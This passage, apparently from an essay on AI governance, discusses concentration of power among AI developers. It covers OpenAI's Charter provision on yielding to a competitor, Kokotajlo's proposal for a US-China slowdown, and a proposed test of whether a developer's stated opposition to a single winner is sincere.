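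Power could remain concentrated even with several builders. Five companies that each answered to their founders could leave the public with very little say, while a single project under democratic control might give it much more. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI, which would be possible with one builder or several.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed slowing AI development through an agreement between the United States and China and spreading power over AI widely. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that even under this plan, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Most people could then no longer pressure the powerful by refusing to work, so control over AI would matter even more than it does now. The plan addresses both haste and concentrated power, but it needs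 two rival governments to agree.

A developer could also yield by no longer training stronger models, while keeping enough researchers and computing power to inspect the winner's. It could make any further help conditional on the winner accepting outside control. The Charter allows for this, since a project that would unduly concentrate power could hardly count as "value-aligned".

A developer that refuses to yield because it believes no one should win alone should also let others limit its lead, or help them catch up, when it is ahead. If it objects to a single winner only when it is behind, it probably just wants to win. OpenAI made its case for competition in November 2026, when it was second in the public rankings, so what it does the next time it leads will be better evidence of what it believes.
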